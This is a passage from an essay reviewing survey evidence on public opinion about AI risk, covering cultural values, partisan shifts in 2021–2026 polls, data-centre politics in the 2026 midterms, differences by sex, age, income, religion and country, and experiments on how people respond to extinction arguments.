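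Participants answered four questions on each of four values: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to everyday risks, and techno-scepticism. The researchers measured techno-scepticism partly by asking whether "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Participants then indicated on five-point scales whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it. They answered the same questions about particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, predictive policing and weapons, after reading two sentences about the benefits and dangers of each.

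The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once. In this model, background and values could affect support for AI directly, or indirectly by changing how much benefit a person expected from it. An individualist might support AI because she dislikes restrictions on what people may build, or because she expects to gain from it. The researchers assumed that values shape opinions about AI and not the reverse, which the model can't prove. The assumption was reasonable in 2021, when few people had thought about AI enough for it to change their values.

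To see how much the four values mattered, the researchers also fitted the model without any effect of values on opinions about AI. The table shows how much of the variation in each opinion the model explained with and without these effects.

| Opinion about AI | Explained with values | Explained without values |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| It will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
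| People should use it | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| Someone should manage it carefully | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate it | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Adding values more than doubled the share of variation the model explained for every opinion except support for use. Values added almost nothing there because expected benefits, which themselves depended on values, already predicted support very well. The researchers also advise caution about the figures for use, which the model fitted less well.

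Techno-sceptics were less supportive of using AI, and individualists were more supportive, as Kahan's theory would suggest. Egalitarians were also more supportive, although they tend to be suspicious of new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that some people may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Risk-averse people also tended to support AI more. Opinions on government regulation depended less on expected benefits and more on political orientation and individualism. Conservatives were warier than liberals of using AI but less willing to let the government regulate it.

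The surprising result for egalitarians may come partly from the questionnaire. Kahan's scales include statements for and against each value, but this worked badly in two pilot surveys, so the researchers kept only the favourable statements for individualism and egalitarianism. Someone who agrees with almost anything would then score high on both values, and might also agree that people should use AI. The two values were less opposed among the public than among the students, and much of that difference disappeared once the researchers removed inattentive respondents. But removing them hardly changed the main results, so careless answers probably explain only a small part of those results.

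The students were far more supportive of using AI than the public was, by 1.17 points on the five-point scale, but the two groups supported government regulation about equally. The students were also less individualistic, less techno-sceptical, more egalitarian and further to the left. The researchers think these differences may explain the students' optimism better than a wish to think well of their own field. One reason is that the students rated the social benefits of recommendation systems slightly lower than the public did, even though technology companies have a large commercial interest in these systems.

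More egalitarian members of the public tended to support AI weapons more, while more egalitarian students tended to support them less. This somewhat resembles what Kahan would expect if informed egalitarians had learned their side's position from campaigns within the field. But the comparison was exploratory, and the students also differed from the public in age, income and nationality. The researchers did not test whether values mattered more among better-informed members of the public, or ask about extinction.

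Concern about AI still varied with people's values after ChatGPT's release. In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed American adults and found that concern varied with trust in science, experience using chatbots, and whether people preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation.

### How the parties changed places

Party is a cruder measure than worldview, but pollsters have recorded it for longer. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party's supporters, including independents who lean towards it, who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

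| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More worried party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 points |

The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, despite a 20-point swing between the parties. The parties also switched places in their expectations about jobs. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought so.

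The change came mostly from people with strong political views. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It did not change significantly among moderates in either party. This fits Kahan's theory, because committed partisans have the most reason to care which view their side holds.

Republicans were the more worried party while Joe Biden was president, and Democrats overtook them after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. This swing also fits a simpler explanation, that people may fear a powerful technology more when they distrust the government in charge of it, whatever their friends think. If so, Republicans should become the more worried party again if a Democrat wins the presidency, which should not happen if views on AI have become a lasting part of party identity. Some of the swing could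 also come from worried people who changed party without changing their minds about AI, though probably not most of it.

Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about human extinction from AI in 2023, but concern has since risen only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Perhaps the alarming news of summer 2026 affected liberals more, or they had more trust in the people sounding the alarm.

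Although a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives is large for a poll, it explains little of why individuals differ. If the two groups were the same size, whether a person was liberal or conservative would account for only about 3% of the variation in concern. More than two in five conservatives were worried about the end of humanity, and nearly two in five liberals were not.

### Why some polls show a gap and others don't

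The apparent gap between the parties depends heavily on the question asked. Two of the polls from the autumn of 2026 used panels recruited at random. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results. Ipsos conducted the other poll in October for ABC News and the Washington Post, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes it.

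Two online polls from September used other questions about the danger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how many people thought AI's risks were very serious. For Politico, Public First asked 2,064 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and Blaze News' *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the answers by how people voted in 2024.

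| Opinion | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality (Ipsos) | 66% | 36% | 30 points |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction (Ipsos) | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI (Ipsos) | 68% | 55% | 13 points |
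| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | None |

The gap over inequality is nearly twice the gap over extinction. Douglas and Wildavsky would have expected roughly this, since people who already object to inequality have more reason to notice a new cause of it. Yet in 2021 egalitarians supported AI more than other people did. Their values probably didn't change much over the next five years, but AI and the public's idea of who would profit from it did.

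Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, the aim that matters most to rationalists. The shares were also similar for protecting workers and promoting innovation, but differed more for preventing environmental harm and competing with other countries.

In this poll, 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Most of the gap came from the "significant risk" answer, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. The shares choosing "moderate risk" were closer, at 29% and 27%. Equal shares thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so that answer taken alone seems to contradict the other polls.

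If politics had made all Harris voters slightly more worried than Trump voters, we would expect about a quarter of them to have given the most extreme answer, but only 17% did. People who are nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity may have reasons unrelated to party, such as a tendency to expect disaster, while politics may influence those who are less sure. Chance may also have hidden a small gap. If each group had about 700 people, the true figures could differ by up to 4 points in either direction.

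The questions also measure different things. Politico asked about the likelihood of one outcome, while a person who calls AI's risks "very serious" may be thinking of jobs, electricity bills or surveillance. Politico also asked about policy. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted to pause AI development and 28% wanted it to continue. Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% against.

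Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports an earlier poll that points the other way. It surveyed 1,004 registered voters, chosen at random from a national voter file, in late February and early March 2026. Of all voters, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 58% of Republicans, 61% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement and 63% of very conservative voters. A subgroup of about 400 has a margin of error of 5 points, so the difference between Republicans and the average is uncertain. But the result makes it unlikely that Democrats were much more afraid than Republicans of losing control of AI that spring.

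In April, a second poll by the same firms found that 53% of Republicans nonetheless had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in the World Values Survey, cites a distinction between accepting AI for one's own use, being willing to let it make decisions, and judging it good for society. This distinction helps to reconcile the two polls.

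What people want done about AI may also depend less on whether they are on the left or right than on how dangerous they think it is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences about regulation with 14,239 observations, reports regression coefficients of 0.63 and 0.53 for seeing a high risk from AI. The coefficients were 0.09 and 0.17 for being on the left and close to zero for being on the right. But this comparison could understate the influence of politics, because if being on the left makes people see more risk, the coefficient for risk will include part of that influence.

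### Signals from Trump, Sanders and Bannon

Most people don't work out for themselves which opinion on AI suits their side, but they can take it from elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other prominent figures. Americans received many such cues in September 2026. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing Vermont senator, proposed a bill to ban developing artificial superintelligence. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

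Republicans received conflicting signals, however. That month, Sanders also headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly with Steve Bannon, a far-right former Trump adviser. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, speakers there demanded a much tougher response to AI. Republicans therefore hear that the warnings are a hoax or that AI is out of control, depending on whether they look to Trump or Bannon.

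Polls show little sign that Republicans have adopted Trump's view. More than half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, and more Trump voters favoured a pause than opposed one. The share of conservatives who worried about the end of humanity was almost the same in September 2026 as in 2023. Trump's rejection of Sanders' bill can't explain the party gap Pew found, because Pew had already finished its survey in June.

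Cues may still have had some effect. Conservative Republicans became calmer about AI in daily life during Trump's second term, and without his influence the summer's news might have frightened them as much as it frightened liberals. Polls can't show what Republicans would have thought if Trump had said something else, but an experiment could, by showing people the same warning attributed to Trump, Sanders, Bannon or no one.

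Voters also don't seem to have decided which party is on which side. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% said the Democrats would do a better job on AI, 21% said the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Fox News reported in April that, between the two parties, 51% of voters preferred the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Views on AI can't easily signal party membership if people can't tell which party holds which view, a difficulty few Americans would have with climate change.

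### Data centres and the midterm elections

Politicians found it easier to campaign on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, than on superintelligence. Republican voters often ignored Trump on this issue too. He said that as a mayor or governor he "would absolutely want" a big data centre for its jobs and taxes, while politicians from both parties backed away from data centres, according to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. A Republican county commission candidate, who is a water-rights lawyer, said that farmers and ranchers were worried about their water.

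Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026. Candidates in both parties went from mostly positive to significantly negative about data centres, and Republicans were more negative than Democrats. Republican voters therefore often heard opposite messages about data centres from the president and the candidate on their ballot.

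Kahan's argument that being wrong does the individual almost no harm fits opinions about extinction better than opinions about a data centre next door, which could raise a person's electricity bill or keep her awake. That gives her a reason to judge the data centre for herself, and may be why local opposition persisted despite the president's disapproval. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the Quinnipiac University poll from September, 55% of Republicans, 76% of independents and 85% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community.

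By the same reasoning, however, the party gap should be smaller over data centres than over extinction, but it is larger. It was 30 points in the Quinnipiac poll. In a July poll described in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, it was 20 points, with 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposing data centres within three miles of their home. Democrats' existing views on the environment may have influenced their response. In the Associated Press poll that Common Dreams cites, about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Yet roughly 60% of people, whatever their party, supported limits on new data centres.

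Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers, reports that in November 2026 voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres or related construction. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives, and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and background.

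That doesn't prove that the issue of data centres won votes for Democrats. Some people may have turned against data centres because the candidate they already preferred did, and one survey can't show which came first.

In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, and most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

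Other issues mattered more to voters. CBS News (2026) reports in its overview of the exit polls that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same about the cost of living. When voters chose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

A vote against data centres is also weak evidence of fear of AI itself. CBS News found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby. But when the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A farmer who wants to keep his water could vote the same way as a rationalist who wants to slow AI down, even if the farmer has never heard the argument about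 extinction.

### Whether education widens the party gap

A party gap alone doesn't favor Kahan's theory over its rivals. Democrats could worry more because they distrust Trump's government, care more about inequality or follow different news. A wider gap among the best informed would be better evidence for the theory. The published reports of these polls can't show whether the gap widens in this way, because they give results by party or ideology, and some by education, but not by education within each party.

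YouGov found that people with and without a degree were about equally worried about extinction, but this doesn't answer the question either. Worry could rise with education in one party and fall with it in the other, leaving the overall averages about equal. Education could also reduce worry without this showing in the averages, because graduates lean Democratic and Democrats are now the more worried party.

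A pollster could test whether education divides the parties over AI risk by comparing the party gap in worry among graduates with the gap among everyone else. If the two gaps were about the same, education would not be dividing the parties. If graduates in both parties were less worried than other people, that would support the original knowledge-deficit view, which holds that people worry because they know too little.

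It is hard to measure whether the partisan gap is wider among people with degrees than among people without them. With a random sample of 2,000 partisans divided evenly by party and degree, the margin of error for that difference would be about 9 points, and real samples are rarely that even. In Kahan's survey, the gap over climate change was only modestly wider among people with higher science and numeracy scores. If those scores are a fair guide to education, one ordinary poll could easily miss an effect of that size over AI. A degree is also a poor substitute for those scores. A test of AI knowledge would be better, as long as it included questions about how developers train AI systems.

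Researchers can start with existing surveys. AP-NORC offers its data for download, and Pew has asked the same question about concern every year since 2021. Pew's data are especially useful because the parties changed places on concern, with the gap shifting 20 points toward Democrats from 2023 to 2026. If well-informed people are the first to learn which view their party holds, the gap should have shifted more among graduates than among people without a degree, perhaps by 30 points versus 14.

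Even that result would not establish the reason. Graduates may follow politics more closely and so know more about which companies support the president and what his government has done about AI. They could change their minds because of those facts rather than to fit in with their friends.

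## Differences by sex, age, income, religion and country

Rationalists and AI researchers differ from the public in more than political party. Both groups are mostly men, and most rationalists are also young, irreligious and well educated. If these traits affect how much people worry about AI, the two groups might disagree with the public simply because of who belongs to them, regardless of what their members know or whom they trust.

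### Women and men

Women are warier of AI than men are. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI, and 61% of women and 49% of men expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Male AI experts are also more optimistic about AI than female experts. In Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys, 22% of men and 12% of women among the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of men and 36% of women among experts. The gap in percentage points was larger among experts, but in both groups men were nearly twice as likely as women to expect a positive effect. Male experts were also more likely than female experts to be more excited than concerned about AI (53% vs. 30%) and to think it would benefit them personally (81% vs. 64%).

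A lack of knowledge about AI probably doesn't explain why women are warier, since the gap exists even among experts. In Quinnipiac's poll, men were more likely than women to feel they knew at least a good amount about AI (49% against 41%), but people who felt they knew more were also more likely to be very concerned. If self-rated knowledge were the only difference between the sexes, slightly fewer women than men would have been very concerned. Lack of experience is also an unlikely explanation. Park (2026), in *The Gender Gap in AI*, reports that men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, though men use them more often.

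Women may expect to lose more from AI. Among employed people in the March poll, 39% of women and 23% of men were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. Workplace could also explain part of the gap between male and female experts, if the women are more likely to work at universities. Pew found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

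### The white male effect

Since the 1990s, American risk researchers have reported that white men rate many dangers, such as nuclear waste and pollution, as less serious than women and non-white men do, a pattern they call the white male effect. In the early research, the sexes differed much less among non-white people, which counts against the idea that women are more cautious by nature.

One explanation is that white men have had more control over dangerous technologies and gained more from them, so they see less to fear. Another is that the least worried men trust experts and authorities more. Kahan argues that white men with a hierarchical and individualist worldview get much of their status from activities such as industry, and play down their dangers to protect that status. If he is right, the effect should mostly disappear when researchers compare people with the same worldview.

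For AI, this pattern holds better for sex than for race. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used latent class analysis to sort 5,255 respondents to Pew's 2024 survey of the public into groups with similar answers. People in the largest group (42.8%) were mostly "very concerned" about problems such as impersonation and job losses, while those in the most alarmed group (29.1%) were mostly "extremely concerned". The smallest group (10.6%) was the least concerned.

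Men had about twice women's odds of being in the least concerned group rather than the largest one. But their odds of being in the most alarmed group were only about 10% lower than women's, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the sexes therefore seems to come mainly from a minority of unworried men. Early research on the white male effect also attributed that effect largely to a minority of white men.

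Race doesn't follow the same pattern. Hispanic respondents had 64% higher odds than white respondents of being in the least concerned group. Black respondents had 40% higher odds of being in the most alarmed group, which Rafe and colleagues connect with the use of algorithms in policing and credit scoring. Republicans had slightly higher odds than Democrats of being in the most alarmed group, although Kahan's explanation implies that conservatives should be calm. But the study didn't examine white men separately, and conservative Republicans have become calmer since 2024, so a white male effect may still appear.

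### The end of young people's enthusiasm

Until recently, young Americans clearly worried less about AI than older Americans. The following figures, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*, are the shares of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
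| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The gap in concern between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 19 points in 2023 to 4 in 2026. The national figure did not show this change because concern fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, who are now the least concerned. The margin of error was 1.8 points for the whole 2026 sample (Pew Research Center, 2026) and is larger for each age group. The remaining differences between some age groups may therefore be due to chance, but the rise in concern among the young since 2021 is much too large to be explained that way.

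Worry about jobs may help explain young people's views of AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of adults under 30 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of people born before 1946. Yet only 26% of Generation Z respondents with jobs were at least somewhat concerned about their own. They may worry more about finding their next job than about losing their current one.

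Generation Z also objects to uses of AI outside work. It opposed the military's use of AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while the oldest group supported it by 47% to 32%.

In the same poll, 64% of Generation Z felt they knew at least a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers, but this familiarity hasn't made young people hopeful. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves. Age groups differ less on other questions. Quinnipiac found that 55% of Generation Z expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, the same as the national figure. Young Americans are clearly no longer unusually relaxed about AI, but whether they are now unusually hostile to it depends on the question.

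### Household income

Richer Americans are much more optimistic about AI. In April 2025, a Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,562 adults found that 60% of people with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% of those below $50,000. By March 2026, the figures were 52% and 26%. The eight-point fall in the richer group could be chance, since the margin of error for the change would be about 11 points if a tenth of each sample earned that much.

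Income makes much less difference to worry, as the March 2026 poll shows.

| Household income | AI will do more good than harm | At least somewhat concerned about AI | Workers who use AI in their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 26% | 79% | 11% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 38% | 84% | 27% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 37% | 83% | 41% |
| Over $200,000 | 52% | 76% | 62% |

The richest and poorest groups were 26 points apart on whether AI would do more good than harm, but only 3 points apart on whether they were concerned about it. Rich people apparently expect more benefit from AI than poor people do, but aren't much less worried.

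Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, thinks people's views depend partly on "who stands to gain or lose". People who use AI at work can see its benefits, and workers in the richest households were nearly six times as likely to use it as those in the poorest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because use at work also rose between the two middle income groups, whose expectations were almost identical.

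Education explains only part of the gap between the richest and poorest groups. In the same poll, 40% of people with a four-year degree expected more good than harm, compared with 31% of those without one. Even if everyone in the richest group had a degree and nobody in the poorest group did, that 9-point difference would account for only about a third of the 26-point gap.

### Religion

There is much less evidence on religion, and the most relevant survey covered a narrower topic than AI risk. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI that could perceive and feel from its own point of view. Such a system might suffer, but whether an AI can feel doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

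The public was more cautious than the researchers about AI with feelings. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build it, compared with 17% of researchers. A government ban divided the public, with 31% in favour and 41% opposed, while 66% of researchers opposed it. More of the public also thought AI with feelings would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them (59%, compared with 46% of researchers).

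More religious members of the public were more supportive of bans, while more religious AI researchers were more supportive of development. These results come from exploratory analyses, which are better for suggesting explanations than confirming them.

Selection is one possible explanation. A religious person who thinks people should not create minds can easily support a ban, but is unlikely to choose a career in AI. The religious people who join the field may already see their work as compatible with their faith, or even as a use of God-given talents.

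Differences between countries could also explain why the more religious researchers were more supportive of AI. The researchers came from many countries, and the analyses adjusted for age, sex, use of AI and political views, but not for country. If the more religious researchers tended to come from countries where people welcome AI, such as India, religion could seem to increase support even if it had no effect. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part.

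The effect of religion may differ from one faith to another. *My Boss the Computer* (2021), a study of students' attitudes to AI managers, found signs that more religious students were more anxious about them if they were Muslim or Buddhist, but slightly less anxious if they were Christian. Its estimates were imprecise, with roughly a one in five chance that more religious Buddhist students were less anxious. In the Clearer Thinking study, being spiritual predicted more concern about AI, but being religious did not. These findings don't explain why rationalists, who are mostly irreligious, are so afraid of AI.

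### Country

Opinions of AI differ far more between countries than between men and women. Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor found that 85% of respondents in China, 80% in India and 77% in Indonesia thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States. *Mapping AI resistance*, a Korea Times article by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, reports similarly low figures for Britain, France and the Netherlands. Only half of Japanese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, so the division is not simply between Asia and the West.

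Some of the difference may come from who answers. Ipsos usually conducts its international surveys online, so its respondents in poorer countries tend to be more urban and better off than average. If richer Indians, like richer Americans, expect more from AI, the Indian figure will be too high.

Frey considers several explanations based on economic development. People who grew up during rapid growth are less likely to think that one group's gain must be another's loss, so they may be less afraid of a technology that changes who does what work. But Poland and Ireland have grown much faster than Spain and Italy and are less enthusiastic about AI, while Argentina and South Africa are among the most optimistic countries despite a generation of stagnation.

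He prefers the explanation that AI competes with experts in rich countries but gives people in poorer countries expertise they never had. A patient in France compares an AI assistant with a doctor she could have seen, while a patient in the Sahel may have no doctor at all.

This explanation is plausible between countries, but the pattern seems to reverse within the United States. Poorer Americans find it hardest to pay for a doctor, yet only 34% of those with household incomes below $50,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in health care, compared with 66% of those above $200,000. Rich professionals, whose expertise Frey thinks AI threatens most, were the most hopeful. Perhaps poor Americans expect AI to replace the care they have, or expect most of the benefit to go to others.

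Trust in institutions may also matter, because people would probably welcome AI more readily if they trusted their government and companies to control it. Most Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies. But high approval of AI in polls doesn't always reflect trust. In China, where the government promotes AI and restricts criticism, some people may give pollsters the official view instead of their own.

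Individualism is a less convincing explanation. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands are all individualist and wary of AI, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualist Americans were more supportive of AI in 2021. Individualism would have to make countries warier but individual people less wary. That could happen if, for example, individualist countries protect workers less, but then the weaker protection would be the real explanation.

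AI researchers show a different pattern from the public. Frey reports that in AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers educated in Asia rated the risk of extinction or a comparably severe loss of control higher than those educated in North America or Europe. He concludes that optimism about AI "does not reflect a failure to consider what could go wrong".

That conclusion goes a little too far, because somebody educated in Beijing may now work in California, and researchers' views don't show what the Chinese or Indian public has considered. But a country's people can like AI products while its researchers fear a catastrophe, because these are opinions about different things. The result also makes it harder to dismiss fear of extinction as a belief local to the Bay Area, though researchers everywhere can read the same arguments online.

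### Whether membership explains the outlook

Most of these traits are weak predictors of what any one person thinks. With the 12-point gap in Quinnipiac's poll, sex would account for only about 1.5% of the variation in whether people are very concerned, in a group with equal numbers of men and women. Country can matter much more. In a group with equal numbers of Chinese and American respondents, it would account for about 23% of the variation in whether people see more benefits than drawbacks, though opinions in those two countries are unusually far apart.

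Rafe and colleagues used ten traits together, including sex, age, income, race, education and politics, to predict which of their four groups a person belonged to. The prediction scored 0.025 on a scale where 0 means no better than giving everyone the same chances and 1 means perfect prediction. Their analysis didn't include worry about extinction. Demographics might predict that worry better, but most polls show only a small gap between parties on extinction, which gives little reason to expect it.

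The shortage of women among AI experts explains little of their optimism. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three quarters of the experts must have been men. If men and women in the general public were mixed in that proportion, about 20% would expect a positive effect. That is only slightly above the public's actual 17%, so most of the 39-point gap between experts and the public remains unexplained.

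Who sits on an expert panel could still affect its results. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 68% of the 272 experts were men, and only 8% of those who gave a region were from Asia. If women and researchers from Asia also rate severe risks higher within that field, a more balanced panel would have rated those risks higher.

Sex and education don't explain why rationalists worry more about AI than the public does, since both would predict less worry. About nine in ten LessWrong users are men, and most have degrees. Men are less concerned about AI than women, and graduates are more hopeful than other people. If a group had nine men for every woman, and its men and women held the same views as men and women in general, about 33% of its members would be very concerned about AI, compared with 38% of the public. Most rationalists lean left, which might now make them somewhat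 more worried, but they were already worried when Democrats were less worried than Republicans.

AI researchers are also mostly men with a technical education, yet they tend to be much more hopeful about AI than people who work on AI risk, so sex and education alone can't explain both outlooks. These traits may better explain who encounters the rationalists' argument, since a young programmer is more likely than a retired nurse to come across LessWrong.

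A combination of traits could still make people receptive to the argument, even if each trait has little effect alone. To test this, researchers would have to present the argument to young, irreligious male programmers who had never read rationalist writing, and compare their reactions with those of other people hearing it for the first time.

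## What happens when people hear the arguments

Some researchers have presented people with an argument or an event and measured what changed. The studies range from showing people a few headlines to having forecasters debate for months.

### Headlines about extinction

Some critics say that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as reproducing biases and spreading misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people from an online panel, most of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound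 like the New York Times.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe of that kind.

The evidence on distraction is more mixed than the study's title suggests. In the first experiment, the existential headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm. In the second, they lowered ratings of how much that harm would matter. The difference was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, and it just missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they ran. The third and largest experiment found no clear effect. Any distraction is therefore probably small, at least right after people read a few headlines.

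*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, accepts the finding but objects to Hoes's use of the phrase "sci-fi doom" in a tweet about it. It argues that any bias she had was against concerns about existential risk. Such a bias would make her result more credible, because the result goes against it.

These headlines gave people a conclusion without the argument for it, so the experiments can't show whether understanding the argument makes a difference. Campaigners have the more practical concern of whether to talk about extinction at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble imagining exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships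 and mental health instead. However, messages that make people worry about their jobs won't necessarily raise concern about extinction.

### Short arguments, with and without objections

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. One argument, which appears in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, was that people will build highly competent AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and these systems will then control the future.

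In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Chance could just about explain the difference between 20% and 15%, because so few people changed their estimates.

In the first poll, by contrast, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimates, often while saying that they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. AI Impacts now thinks this happened because it had listed counterarguments under each argument. When it removed them, estimates went up overall. That suggests people respond to reasons, but a campaigner can't remove the counterarguments from a public debate.

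As a decoy, AI Impacts included the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production among the eleven arguments that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was also the third worst at raising estimates. This is some evidence that people who can't check an argument have trouble telling a good one from a bad one, but it is weak because only about 45 people read each argument, and someone who calls an argument compelling may just mean that it sounds true.

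The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. Distrust of experts could explain this, but a reader of the post suggested that the number in the argument could too. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction, but half of the participants had started at 11% or higher, so those who fully trusted the experts would have had good reason to lower their estimates.

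Small changes in such estimates are hard to interpret because the estimates depend so much on how the question is asked. AI Impacts found that people gave much lower estimates when they chose from ranges, which included "under 1%", than when they typed a number or moved a slider. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower, according to a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect surprised the team.

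### An evening at Harvard

A longer explanation had a larger effect on a friendlier audience. In March 2026, MIRI president Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

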